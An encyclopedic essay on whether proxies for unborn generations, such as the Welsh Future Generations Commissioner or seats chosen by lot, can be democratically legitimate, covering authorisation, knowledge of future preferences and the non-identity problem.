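# Democratic-legitimacy objections to giving unborn people a voice in government

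## What is proposed, and what makes a decision democratic

Political representation of future generations means giving someone alive today a formal role in government on behalf of people who do not yet exist. The role may go to a single official, a few legislators in reserved seats or a whole chamber. Israel, Hungary and Wales have each created such an office, and political theorists have designed many stronger ones. Critics argue that nobody can hold such a role democratically.

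The dispute concerns people not yet conceived, called "future people" here. Their interests can differ from those of children and young adults alive today. In *Enfranchising the future*, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey give the example of climate policy, where the young may prefer spending on adaptation, which helps them soon, to emission cuts, whose benefits come much later.

The proposals start from a complaint about elections. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, a United Nations body under Gro Harlem Brundtland, observed that future generations do not vote, have no political or financial power and cannot challenge present decisions. "We act as we do because we can get away with it," it wrote. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, quotes the passage and explains that legislators answer to present voters and interest groups every few years,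 so they have little reason to burden those voters for the sake of people who come later. Even a politician who privately takes the long view faces this pressure, because anyone who wants re-election depends on an electorate that is often impatient, as Ekeli (2016) points out in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*.

Future people also cannot go to court, although some courts let living people sue on their behalf. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines accepted a suit against timber licences from children who, acting through their parents, claimed to represent both their own generation and unborn ones.

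### Authorisation, accountability and legitimacy

Suppose the tenants of an apartment block need a new roof and elect one of their neighbours to deal with the builders. Their vote gives her the right to speak and decide for them, which is called authorisation. Afterwards they can question her about the bill and replace her if she has done badly, a power political theorists call accountability. She is their delegate if they told her exactly which offer to accept, and their trustee if they left her to judge what would be best for them.

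When tenants vote to repair their roof, a tenant who voted against the repair still has a reason to pay her share, because she had the same say as everyone else. The decision has democratic legitimacy, which comes from how the tenants made it, whether or not it was wise or fair. If a stranger had ordered the same repair at the same price, the roof would be just as good, but the tenants could still ask what gave him the right to order it.

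If the roof will last forty years, many of the people who will live under it and keep paying off the loan have not moved in yet, and some have not been conceived. A tenant might agree that these people deserve a sound roof and a manageable debt, but doubt that anyone at the meeting can represent them. These positions are compatible, and a good deal of confusion in this debate comes from treating an argument that future people's interests deserve protection as if it showed that someone can represent those people democratically.

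Hanna Pitkin's classic definition of representation, which Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey adopt, helps to distinguish representatives from guardians and proxies. Pitkin defines representing as making present in some sense what is not literally present. It involves attribution, which means that the representative's acts count as acts of the represented. In this sense, Americans make law through Congress. A lawyer or a guardian may work hard for someone's benefit without any such attribution. On the traditional view, attribution holds only if the represented have authorised the representative or can hold her to account (or both), and if what she does corresponds to their interests. A guardian for future people, meaning an appointed official who must protect their interests, therefore makes a more modest claim than a representative does. "Proxy" is a neutral word for any living person or group that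 stands in for future people, whether by election, appointment or lot.

### Two arguments for a voice

Zwarthoed, following a distinction of Ludvig Beckman's from 2013, separates two reasons for creating a proxy.

The justice-based case for a proxy begins with what the living owe to later people. Some philosophers hold that each generation should have enough, others that each should have an equal share. John Rawls held that a society must save until it can secure just institutions, after which further saving is optional. The case can rest on any of these theories, provided it requires more than governments would do if they carried on as usual. A proxy is then justified if elections lead governments to neglect their duties to later people and the proxy would help correct this. It is not justified if it makes no difference or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. On this view, there are also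 alternatives to representation, including constitutional clauses, extra votes that parents cast for their children, and pensions for politicians that depend on the long-term results of their decisions.

According to the democracy-based case for giving future people a voice, the way governments make decisions is flawed even when the decisions are good. Its usual premise is the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin's 2007 version is very broad and gives the right to take part to everyone with interests that any possible decision, under any possible agenda, will probably affect. In *Constitutional Experiments*, Ekeli (2009) defends a narrower version, limited to serious effects on people's living conditions and life prospects, and treats it as a presumption that other considerations may outweigh. Either version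 can easily be extended to future people, since decisions about nuclear waste or biodiversity will shape lives centuries from now. Excluding women from the vote was unjust partly because other people's decisions affected them so heavily, and supporters see no reason why being unborn should justify exclusion when sex did not.

Whether the principle gives future people a claim to a say depends largely on what "affects" means. Most writers read it causally, so a decision affects people if it changes something they have an interest in. Beckman considers a legal reading, in which a decision affects people if it determines their legal rights and duties. Each generation can repeal the laws it inherits, so on the legal reading present decisions do not affect future people, and the principle gives them no claim to a say.

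The causal reading leaves open how large a say future people should have. They may vastly outnumber the living, and if each of them counted for one vote, their proxies would always win. Supporters need either a further argument for giving them a smaller share or a way to leave the electorate as it is and restrict what it may do, for instance by giving a proxy a veto.

Deliberative democrats reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They hold that a decision's legitimacy comes from open discussion among those it affects, or their representatives, and only partly from counting votes. They expect that a legislator who knows she must justify a bill to a proxy for future people will start to weigh those people's interests before drafting it. Proxies would also contribute information and proposals that nobody else in the chamber has a motive to supply.

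The two cases call for different institutions. If an advisory commission secures a fair distribution between generations, the justice-based case is satisfied and gives no reason to let the commission make law. The democracy-based case is about future people's share of power, not their share of economic and social advantages, and Zwarthoed infers that their proxies might need the same law-making powers as other legislators. An adviser would not give them a fair share of power, even if ministers always followed its advice. A small block of reserved seats that lost every vote would give future people a formal share of power but do nothing for justice. An objection that defeats a design under one case may therefore not matter under the other.

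### The designs, from advice to veto

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is the best-known working example and is at the weak end of the scale. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Welsh Ministers, who form the devolved government, appoint the commissioner after consulting the responsible committee of the elected assembly. In practice the First Minister chooses, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). The term is seven years. Sophie Howe served from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker followed her.

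The commissioner's general duty is to promote sustainable development, in particular by acting as "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs", and to monitor how far public bodies meet the well-being objectives they set themselves. There are 55 such bodies, including the Welsh Ministers, the local authorities and the health boards. Most of the commissioner's powers under the Act are to advise, encourage and carry out research. According to Minnis's briefing for the Welsh Parliament, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (2026), the strongest is the "section 20 review", an inquiry into whether a body is safeguarding the ability of future generations to meet their needs. The commissioner can demand information for the review and must publish the results. Howe carried out two, one on public procurement and one on the Welsh Government itself.

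The Act requires a body that receives recommendations from a review to take all reasonable steps to follow them, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on another course of action. A body that does not follow them must publish its reasons and describe any alternative it has chosen. The commissioner can therefore require a public explanation but cannot make the body comply. He cannot vote on legislation or delay it.

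Other proposals would choose a second chamber by lot. Vandamme and Verret-Hamelin, in *A Randomly Selected Chamber*, would draw its members from everyone in the country with political rights and leave the powers of the elected first chamber unchanged. Michael MacKenzie designed such a chamber specifically for future interests. Its members would be paid and selected by stratified random sampling, and half would leave each year. They could review bills and require the first chamber to amend them, but could not legislate. Dennis Thompson would let a citizens' assembly temporarily suspend a harmful law and demand "posterity impact statements" from the government.

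Choosing members by lot is attractive partly because they have no re-election to worry about. Thompson adds that ordinary citizens today are more likely than members of an expert commission to resemble the ordinary citizens of the future. In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, John would go further and give members a financial stake in the future. In the simplest version, auditors would set the members' pension bonuses about thirty years later, based on how well their decisions had served later generations.

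Tine Stein's ecological council would have a similar power to delay bills, if they threatened serious environmental harm. Its members would be chosen differently, with the legislature electing each to a single nine-year term.

Kristian Skagen Ekeli's 2005 scheme would put the proxies in the legislature itself. Every citizen would cast two votes, one for an ordinary representative and one for a representative of future generations, and the second group would hold perhaps 5% of the seats. Candidates for those seats would come from parties founded to protect future people. The courts would enforce a ban on ordinary parties, trade unions, employers' organisations and company lobbies setting up such parties. The special members would vote on all laws. If a qualified majority of them thought a law would harm future people, they could delay it for two years or until after the next election.

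Ekeli's later design, from a 2009 article, relies on ordinary legislators instead of special seats. Any third of them could delay a bill until after an election, or send it to a referendum, if they made a plausible initial case that it would seriously harm future generations. A court would settle disputes about whether they had made such a case.

Andrew Dobson's 1996 scheme also reserves seats, but only environmental groups and their members, which Dobson calls the environmental sustainability lobby, could vote for the representatives or stand as candidates. They would serve as a substitute electorate for future people because they are presumed to care about them and to know something about the threats they face. They would re-elect representatives who served future people well and remove those who did not. Dobson recognised that this would give environmentalists two votes and everyone else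 one, and suggested that they might give up their ordinary vote.

Dobson's scheme is hard to place exactly on the scale. The representatives would have the same powers as other legislators to propose bills and vote on them, with no special right of delay. Dobson never fixed the number of seats, and Ekeli assumes 5 or 10% for the sake of discussion. The scheme ranks above Ekeli's because it would let one section of living citizens alone decide who speaks for the future. The well-known weaknesses of the two schemes concern how voters would use the second vote and how narrow an environmental electorate would be.

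The strongest proposal is an office that can stop a law. In *Guardians of the Future*, written for the British think tank Green House, Read (2012) proposes a body of Guardians chosen by lot, as juries are. They could veto legislation likely to do substantial harm to society in the future, review major administrative decisions and initiate bills to protect future people's basic needs. In a shorter piece for openDemocracy, Read places them in a new house above the existing upper house. His main argument is democratic. He holds that a people extends through time, so future people already belong to the demos, the body of people who are supposed to rule. He invites readers who are unpersuaded to substitute an argument from care for future people, which is close to the justice-based case. Readers who accept only that argument have to ask whether a veto would protect future people better than a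 milder measure.

Objections to these designs attack the connection between proxy and future people at five links:

- **Appointment:** whether anyone can authorise a proxy on behalf of people who do not exist.
- **Knowledge:** how the proxy could find out what those people would want or need.
- **Identity:** who the represented are, when the policy under discussion will itself affect who is born.
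- **Power:** what entitles the proxy to delay or overrule the choices of living voters.
- **Control:** who can question or remove a proxy who serves future people badly, or who uses the office for somebody else's ends.

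## Who can speak for people who do not exist, and how they would know what to say

The annual report that Future Generations Wales published in July 2026 has a foreword by "Ameerah", a fictional ten-year-old girl writing from 2050. She thanks today's Wales for the clean air, for taking difficult decisions and for thinking about what she would need. "You said Cymru Can," she ends. "And you made life better for me." Cymru is Welsh for Wales, and *Cymru Can* is the strategy that the commissioner, Derek Walker, is carrying out.

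Walker explains that Ameerah has the first word because we can only understand the future by imagining ourselves looking back from it. Imagining this is harmless and may well be useful. But Walker also writes that he made each of his recommendations, which range from health spending and food security to fair pay and access to culture, "with Ameerah in mind", and in the foreword she endorses his strategy by name. Whoever wrote her lines could just as easily have made her complain about the public debt. Ameerah will not be born until about 2040, so she cannot object to the words attributed to her, as a living ten-year-old could.

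According to Zwarthoed, constituents ordinarily select their representative, tell her what they want, and monitor what she does. Ameerah can do none of these things. The First Minister chose Walker, nobody can ask Ameerah for instructions, and Walker's term will end about ten years before she is born. Critics conclude that he cannot be her representative, however well he does his job.

Gosseries (2024) concludes in *What Is Intergenerational Justice?* that we cannot claim to act democratically towards people whose lives will never overlap with ours, because they cannot take part in our votes and deliberations, but we can still aim to act justly towards them. He thinks we should be careful about saying that an institution represents them. The living still have to argue democratically among themselves about what they owe to later people. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, also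 expects the representation of future generations to remain inadequate, because they cannot hold their representatives accountable as living people can.

Santos Campos (2024), in *The Semi-Future Democracy*, proposes to test claims about future people by applying them to ourselves, since we are the future people of the past. His students often disagree about questions such as whether the dictators of earlier centuries represented us when they spoke about their nation's future, even when they all accept that we have duties to future people. He also imagines a citizen who may exchange her vote for a proxy she cannot choose, communicate with or hold to account. He doubts that anyone would accept, which seems right, but the comparison is a little unfair to proxies because the citizen would lose a vote she already has, while Ameerah has none to lose. Ameerah may be better off with a proxy than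 with nobody, even if a proxy is a poor substitute for a vote.

### Replies to the authority objection

Defenders of proxies often reply that Walker does not need Ameerah's instructions if he acts as her trustee. Zwarthoed supports this with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person needs only interests to have a representative. This reply addresses Ameerah's inability to instruct Walker, but not her inability to choose or remove him. Voters permit an elected trustee to use her judgment, and they can remove her if they dislike the results. Without the election and the threat of removal, she is like a small child's guardian.

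Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, concedes that future people cannot hold anyone accountable and proposes accountability to a role instead. People who take on an office with clear duties often come to think and act as the office requires, so those duties could substitute for the missing constituents. Somebody alive would still have to interpret the duties and notice when the office-holder fell short.

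A second reply relies on choosing the right person. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge points out that constituents can control a representative by threatening to remove her, or can take more care at the start to choose someone who already shares their aims, as parents do with a nanny. Zwarthoed suggests that if a proxy's aims match the interests of future people, nobody needs to monitor her. Israel required its commissioner to be an expert in relevant fields, and Hungary requires a law degree and an excellent academic record on the environment.

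Parents, however, know the child, can see how she is getting on and can dismiss the nanny. The people who choose a proxy for the future know nobody they are choosing for, and their own neglect of the future is supposed to be the reason a proxy is needed. Jensen called this the "Münchhausen problem" in 2015, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If living people care too little about the future, we cannot trust them to pick its guardians, and if they care enough, guardians are hardly needed. Zwarthoed answers that a proxy's presence may change what living people care about. That is plausible, but it is a claim about good effects, so it supports the justice-based case and does not show that future people authorised anyone.

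Anja Karnein's model of surrogate representation also draws on Mansbridge, who noted that legislators often act for people outside their own districts. A gay senator from Massachusetts may speak for gay people all over the United States, most of whom had no chance to vote for that senator. Karnein argues that someone can represent such a group if her personal characteristics or the positions she defends show that she is suited to it. Santos Campos objects that resembling a group does not make someone its representative. A school council can mirror the teachers, parents and pupils without having any right to act for the school. A gay man in Texas who dislikes the Massachusetts senator's speeches can also say so in public, and he has senators of his own. A surrogate for Ameerah might be an excellent guardian, but Ameerah could not object to what she said or turn to a representative of her own.

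Some theorists hold that a person becomes a representative when a relevant audience other than the people she represents, such as a court or an international organisation, accepts her as one. Gonzalez-Ricoy describes this view in *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association). The Philippine court that let children sue for unborn generations was an audience of this kind. This explains how a proxy can gain a recognised position, which matters a great deal in practice. But an international body can also seat a dictator's envoy, so recognition does not make the position democratic when the people represented have not authorised the proxy.

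Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, offer the most developed reply. They begin with Michael Saward's theory that a representative claims to speak for a group, which can accept or reject the claim. Future people can do neither, so Byskov and Hyams ask whom they would accept. Under their "hypothetical acceptance criterion", a legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent future people's interests in a way we can reasonably expect they would approve of if they could. They compare such a representative to a relative who consents to treatment for a patient who cannot, and who must decide according to what the patient would have agreed to.

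Since anybody can claim that future people would approve of him, Byskov and Hyams propose two more practical tests. The representative should have lived with the harms of climate change, because expert advisers can give her data but not that experience. She should also have a strong motive to represent future people fairly. Candidates can fake a motive, so Byskov and Hyams cite psychological studies which suggest that people feel empathy for others going through what they have been through, and that this empathy leads them to help. Both tests favour members of communities that climate change has already harmed. These people might still prefer flood defences now, funded by debt that later generations will have to repay. Byskov and Hyams answer that many measures, such as reducing inequality, help both present and future people, and that empathy should restrain the temptation to put the present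 first.

The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a relative usually remembers what the patient used to say about hospitals and may have to face her when she wakes up. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had earlier raised a broader doubt about hypothetical agreement. He argued against Rawls that if an arrangement is fair and sensible, that is already the reason to accept it, and saying that I would have agreed adds nothing. Byskov and Hyams take no side on this, but note that readers who agree with Dworkin can treat their criterion as a demand for fair consideration of future people's interests. On that reading it is a good standard for choosing a guardian, but it no longer depends on anyone's acceptance, real or imagined.

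Santos Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, gives up on representing future people and looks for living people whose interests resemble theirs. He argues that the represented must be existing human beings who have politically relevant interests at stake and are subject to the decisions. Children meet these conditions although they cannot vote. They also have present interests in the distant future, such as living a full lifespan and exercising political rights as adults. Suppose Anna is born today and Ben is born just before her eighteenth birthday. Ben will have the same interest in becoming a full citizen that Anna has now. A legislature that always protects the interests of its youngest citizens therefore does something for Ben before he exists.

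Of all the replies, this one comes closest to democratic representation, but the legislature represents children, so future people benefit only as far as their interests coincide with those of a living child. A waste store might hold safely for 150 years and then leak. No child alive today would be there when it did, and by the time the leak threatened a living child, the chance to prevent it cheaply might have passed. Santos Campos thinks his argument might help to justify protecting people in the very distant future, but it handles long-delayed harms worst.

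### Whether the living govern future people

All these replies try to supply a substitute for authorisation. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, Ludvig Beckman (2025) disagrees with Gosseries on two points, which have opposing implications. He argues that some claims to represent people can meet democratic standards without authorisation, which helps the case for commissioners. But he also rejects Gosseries's view that present decisions govern future people and so must meet the demands of democratic legitimacy.

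Beckman argues that burdening people is neither sufficient nor necessary for governing them. A factory that poisons a river burdens the town downstream but does not govern it, and a government whose rules burdened nobody would still be a government. De facto authority matters more, which means roughly that people in fact treat someone's directives as binding. Beckman thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have this authority over another. His 2013 point about repeal supports this. If the Welsh parliament of 2050 dislikes the Act that created the commissioner, it can abolish both the Act and the office. On this view, it is not a democratic failing that Ameerah never authorised our laws, because they do not govern her.

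Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, argues that even a perfect proxy could not give future people all the powers of democratic citizens. Citizens take part in making decisions, and they also have the power to create and amend the constitution under which they make them. A proxy might feasibly give future people a part in decisions, but nobody unborn can have that constitutional power. He concludes that justice should guide our concern for the long term.

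Repeal is often a weak remedy, though. Thompson points out that by the time future citizens can change a law, the damage may already be done. Cancelling a mining licence, for example, does not restore the mountain. Future citizens may also inherit political institutions too weak to cope with the damage. Santos Campos adds the example of urban planning and infrastructure, which commit later people to a pattern they did not choose. He counts this as an exercise of power over them, even though nobody is giving them orders.

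Beckman could accept all these examples and reply that an irreversible burden is still only a burden. Thompson does show that the living have a power over later people that those people cannot undo or return. That is enough for the justice-based case, because it gives the living a strong reason to restrain themselves and perhaps to appoint someone to remind them. A defender of the democracy-based case also has to show that this power, like the power to make law, needs the consent of the people it affects. The best examples for that argument are probably constitutional clauses that are almost impossible to amend, because citizens who follow them do seem to be obeying the dead.

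### What a proxy would need to know

Even if Walker had every right to write Ameerah's lines, he would still have to work out what to put in them. This is difficult because, as Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn explain in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, societies shape what people want, and people who grow up in cities may not value wilderness at all. Future people will also disagree with one another, as we do, so they will have no single view for a proxy to report. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Representing future generations in the political process* warns that they may be no wiser or more compassionate than we are and may hold values very alien to ours. A proxy who expected this would have to choose between speaking for what they will want and what he thinks they ought to want.

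Zwarthoed finds it somewhat reassuring that we can partly predict the next generation's values because we educate it. But our influence on those values also causes a deeper problem. If Wales builds over its last wild uplands, people born a century later may not miss them. A proxy who relied on their predicted preferences would then report that the building did no harm, even though the building had helped produce those preferences. Philosophers call preferences that adjust to what is available "adaptive".

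Gosseries considers a deliberate version, in which we raise children to have frugal tastes and then leave them a poorer world. He argues that the frugal upbringing would not entitle us to do that. He even suggests that education might preserve a gap between what people learn to want and what the world can give them, which would at least let them recognise that something is missing.

These doubts matter little for basic physical needs. Zwarthoed notes that people in very different circumstances will all need clean water, fresh air and nutritious food. Thompson admits that we cannot be sure future citizens will want national parks, or even need renewable fuels, but thinks we can safely assume they will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. He cites the philosopher Brian Barry, who wrote that our remote descendants' tastes "are unlikely to include a desire for skin cancer".

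A proxy who kept to basic needs could therefore speak with confidence about a polluted reservoir, but could say little about the uplands unless they fed it. Walker's advice on food security and climate adaptation easily meets this standard, but his advice on access to culture does not. Even knowing that future people will need clean water does not settle how much the living should spend on it when they have urgent needs of their own.

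Beyleveld and colleagues extend the list by asking what anyone needs in order to act at all, using an argument from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. I cannot pursue any purpose without certain conditions, so I have reason to defend my having them. If I also believe in human rights, which belong equally to everyone capable of acting, I must grant everyone else the same protection. Future people will be capable of acting too, so they will have these rights whatever they turn out to prefer. Life, health, food, shelter and freedom of action come first. Next are things people need to keep their existing abilities, such as accurate information, and then things that improve those abilities, such as further education. When rights conflict, the one more necessary for action takes priority.

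Beyleveld and colleagues then match a proxy's power to what it can know. They think a constitutional court, such as Germany's, should be able to reject laws that violate the basic rights of future citizens, as it already can for living ones. For preferences, which we have to guess, they favour weaker arrangements such as an advisory council. A threat to drinking water could thus go to the court, while the council would normally advise on the uplands. This sensible division gives the commissioner's advisory powers a better rationale than Ameerah does. But enforcing someone's rights does not make a court her representative. Beyleveld and colleagues also accept that the ranking of rights does not settle every conflict, and that people then need a procedure whose outcome binds those who disagree. Future people cannot take part in that procedure either.

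Thompson argues instead that because we do not know what future citizens will want, we should protect their ability to decide for themselves, an approach he calls democratic trusteeship. His trustees look after the democratic process and leave the rest of future people's welfare to others. In the less demanding version, each generation must leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as it has. Thompson models this on John Locke's rule that a person who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. In the more demanding version, each generation must increase its successors' control as far as it can without reducing its own.

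Trustees of this kind need not know which voting system future citizens will prefer, as long as those citizens remain able to change it. They could suspend a law only if it seriously impaired future democratic capacities, and independent judges would review the challenge. They could also make governments publish an annual account of gains and losses in democratic control. This is still guardianship, since future people would have no more control over these trustees than over Walker, but it leaves a trustee much less room to pass off her own preferences as theirs. The trustees could not act to give Ameerah clean air unless pollution threatened democracy itself, but at eighteen she would be able to vote for a different policy.

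The proposal's weakness is that a people can keep its power to decide while losing most of the options it might have chosen. Wales could build over its uplands without weakening any democratic institution. If voters a century later wanted the uplands back, they would still have a working parliament, but the uplands would be gone. To protect them, a guardian would need a further argument for keeping options open, and would have to persuade living voters that an option nobody may ever want is worth what they would give up to keep it.

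## The non-identity problem and who is being represented

Suppose Wales builds over its last wild uplands. People move to the new towns for work, meet partners there and have children. A century and a half later, a woman descended from one of these couples regrets that there are no wild uplands left to walk in, and blames the planners. But if Wales had kept the uplands, her ancestors would not have met and she would never have existed.

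Her complaint faces the non-identity problem: a policy that changes who is born seems to leave no one born under it worse off. Even a proxy who knew exactly what future people will want would have this problem, because the decision he speaks on for them also helps determine who they will be.

### How a policy changes who is born

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) starts from the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and one sperm out of millions. If your parents had conceived a child even a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have fertilised the egg. To keep the claim uncontroversial, Parfit says only that you would never have existed if they had not conceived you within a month of when they did.

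Large policies change these timings. A policy that slightly raises the standard of living for a century alters people's lives, so some marry different people, and couples who would have married anyway have their children at different times. The share of the population that owes its existence to the policy grows with each generation. Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries, no one living in the community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He asks how many of us could truly claim we would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never existed.

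Suppose a community must either conserve or deplete certain resources. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries, though their lives will still be worth living. If it conserves them, different people will be born later and live better lives, and the people who would have suffered from depletion will never exist. So unless a life worth living is worse than no life, depletion is worse for nobody who ever lives.

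The puzzle arises because the victims of the depletion would not have existed without it, not because we don't know who they will be. Suppose, as Parfit does, that I leave broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later. I have harmed that child, although I could not have known who it would be, because the same child would have walked through unhurt if I had buried the glass.

Parfit thinks the objection to depletion is just as strong as it would be if the same people were going to exist either way. He explains this partly by a principle for comparing two outcomes with equally large populations: the outcome in which people have poorer lives is the worse one, even if the two populations consist of different people. This gives a government a moral reason to conserve, and perhaps to appoint a proxy who will remind it to, even if it cannot identify anyone whom depletion would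 make worse off.

### Tännsjö's argument against representation

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model* (2007), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö used Parfit's reasoning to argue against proxies for future people. His aim was to defend the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should take part in it. If our decisions affect future people, who cannot take part, then the principle demands something impossible.

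Tännsjö argues that reserved seats do not solve this problem, because future people could not hold the occupants responsible. He also rejects including only the people who are available, because if those with most at stake are missing, the decision may be biased in favour of those included. He avoids the problem by denying that ordinary political decisions affect distant future people at all, and he argues for this by dividing those future people into three classes.

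Necessary people will exist whichever way a decision goes. The decision could affect them, but a few generations after a major political choice, hardly any future people will be necessary in this sense. The exceptions would probably live somewhere so isolated that the choice made no real difference to them. Actual people will in fact exist, given the decisions that we and others make. A different decision would have replaced them with other people, so it would not have improved their lives. Merely possible people would have existed if the decision had gone another way. Since they never exist, nothing we do affects them.

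Tännsjö applies this even to people whose lives are too miserable to be worth living. They might well object to having been created, but they would not have been better off if we had not created them, since they would not have existed. This is the hardest part of the argument to accept, because it uses "affect" so narrowly that creating someone who will only suffer does not affect her, and most people use the word more broadly.

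Tännsjö allows that one person can harm another many generations later, for example by hiding a can of poisoned food that someone eventually finds. He also limits his conclusion to people several generations away, since he expects our ordinary concern for children and grandchildren to take care of nearer descendants. Within those limits, the all-affected principle still holds but gives future people no claim to a say. Beckman reached a similar result by reading "affects" in a legal sense, whereas Tännsjö uses the everyday causal sense that supporters of proxies rely on. Lawrence and Reder (2025) still draw on the all-affected principle in their case for proxy representation.

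### Counting the votes of people who may never exist

A supporter of proxies could argue that bringing someone into existence does affect her. Rose (2016) counts future people's existence and identity among the things that depend on us in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*. This use of "affect" is reasonable, since few things matter more to a person than whether she exists. Tännsjö accepts it for the sake of argument and asks how the proxies would vote.

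Suppose that under policy A, 10 billion people will live very happy lives, while under policy B, 11 billion other people will live lives barely worth living. If the proxies speak for whoever will actually exist, they will report that their constituents are happy with whichever policy we choose, since those people would not have existed under the other one, so consulting the proxies is pointless.

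We might instead give every possible person one vote. B then wins by 11 billion to 10 billion, which Tännsjö thinks is even worse.

Tännsjö next suggests weighting votes by stakes, measuring each person's stake by how much better her life would be than not existing. He gives no figures for welfare, but if, for illustration, each life under A has a value of 100 and each life under B a value of 1, A receives 10 billion × 100 = 1,000 billion votes and B receives 11 billion × 1 = 11 billion, so A wins. But if B produced more than 1,000 billion people at level 1, they would outvote the 10 billion at level 100. Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to this kind of result, in which a large enough population of barely good lives counts as better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

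Voting by stakes would in effect implement total utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about the greatest sum of welfare. Tännsjö is a total utilitarian and accepts the repugnant conclusion, but he recognises that many people would not. They could give less weight to lives that are barely good, but he replies that such adjustments come from particular moral views, not from democracy as a way of adding up interests. We therefore cannot use the election to decide which population to prefer, because we have to decide that before we can hand out the votes.

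Losing an election of this kind is also odd. A tenant who is outvoted on the roof still lives in the building and can argue for a different decision next year. But if A wins, the 11 billion people who "voted" for B never exist, so they can't accept or resist the decision.

### Replies about harm and justice

Tremmel (2014), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, tries to block the non-identity argument before it can be applied to voting. He uses an example from Gosseries in which a seventeen-year-old asks her father why he polluted the air by driving to work when he could have cycled. The father answers that if he had cycled, he would have come home at a different time and she would never have been conceived.

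Tremmel suggests that the daughter answer her father by mentioning Petra, the seventeen-year-old next door, who breathes the same air but whose conception had nothing to do with his car. This is a good answer to the father, but Tremmel concedes that it does not work against a government, because government policies also affect when the neighbours have children.

Tremmel's other reply is meant to cover governments too. The daughter points out that her conception also depended on the traffic, on whether her father stopped to pet the cat and on his trip to the refrigerator. Tremmel argues that with so many factors at work, it is misleading to single out the drive, or a national energy policy, as the cause of anyone's existence. Similarly, a judge explaining a car crash does not list among its causes the fact that no comet had destroyed the road.

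But Parfit's argument requires only that the person would not have existed without the policy, not that the policy was the main cause of their birth. If petting a cat can change who is born, so can a national energy policy. Tremmel's own estimates support this. He calculates that if Germany's decision to build nuclear power stations had changed the family plans of a quarter of the population, it would have taken 180 years for the country to consist entirely of different individuals. If the policy had been so dangerous that it disrupted the plans of 90%, only one unaffected individual would be left after almost ninety years. Had Tremmel's reply succeeded, future people would be ordinary victims of bad policies, and both cases for a proxy would still stand.

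Lukas Meyer instead redefines harm so that an action harms someone if it causes her quality of life to fall below a certain threshold, even if she would not otherwise have existed. If we set the threshold at a decent life, and the people under policy B fall below it, then B harms them and A harms nobody, which is a better result than the votes gave.

Gosseries objects that a threshold account of harm cannot explain why it is unjust to choose a policy that leaves everyone moderately well off over one that would leave everyone very well off. Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, thinks the account can be extended. If falling below the threshold is a harm, rising above it is a benefit, and benefits can be distributed unjustly even if nobody is harmed.

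A threshold helps the justice-based case much more than the democracy-based one. It makes B's people "affected", which gives them a claim to a say, but if they are glad to be alive, they would use that say to support B. Parfit tells of a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His mother had been fourteen when she had him, and their early years were hard, but he was glad to exist and resented the suggestion that she should have waited. A guardian could still argue that children deserve a better start, but she could not present this as the man's own view, just as a proxy who opposed B could not claim to be expressing the view of B's people.

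Gosseries argues that we can wrong people without harming them, because duties of distributive justice concern how benefits and burdens are shared between generations. So depleting resources can be unjust if it leaves later people with less than a fair share, even though those particular people could not have had more.

Unruh's main worry is that harm still seems to matter. She compares two energy policies. One creates risks within the next hundred years for people who will exist anyway, and the other creates similar risks for people in the distant future who will exist only because of the policy. Both may be unjust, but only the first also makes people worse off, so our reasons to avoid it look stronger. Someone could use this difference to justify giving distant people's welfare less weight. Unruh also reports Anca Gheaus and Tim Meijers's objection that Gosseries has to accept injustices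 with no victims.

These drawbacks do not defeat the justice-based case, since even a weaker duty might be enough to justify a commissioner. But Gosseries's solution cannot support the democracy-based case, which begins with people whom a decision affects. His solution explains how a policy can be unjust without showing that the policy affects anyone in Tännsjö's sense.

Another response to the problem relies on the overlap between generations. Once the daughter has been conceived, further pollution can make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. According to Tremmel, Gosseries once proposed that the father should then catch up, so that he still leaves her a clean environment by the end of his life. This gives living people duties to those who arrive during their lifetimes. But the daughter is no longer a future person by the time these duties apply, and people alive today will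 not overlap with those who would be living near a waste store if it leaked 150 years from now.

### Whoever they turn out to be

A proxy may not need to consider which individuals will be born. Whoever lives in Wales in 2176 will need clean water, and the proxy can ask for it on their behalf. Beyleveld and colleagues answer the non-identity problem this way. They derive their list of rights from what any agent needs in order to act, so the list leaves out the personal features that distinguish one possible population from another.

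Tännsjö says that when he presented his paper, people several times raised a version of this reply: surely future people will share an interest in our not disposing of nuclear waste carelessly. He answers that each of them, if her life is worth living, must be glad that we disposed of it as we did, because otherwise she would not exist. He finds it hard to believe that they could all share an interest that none of them has individually. He thinks careless disposal is wrong, but he would explain why without appealing to their interests.

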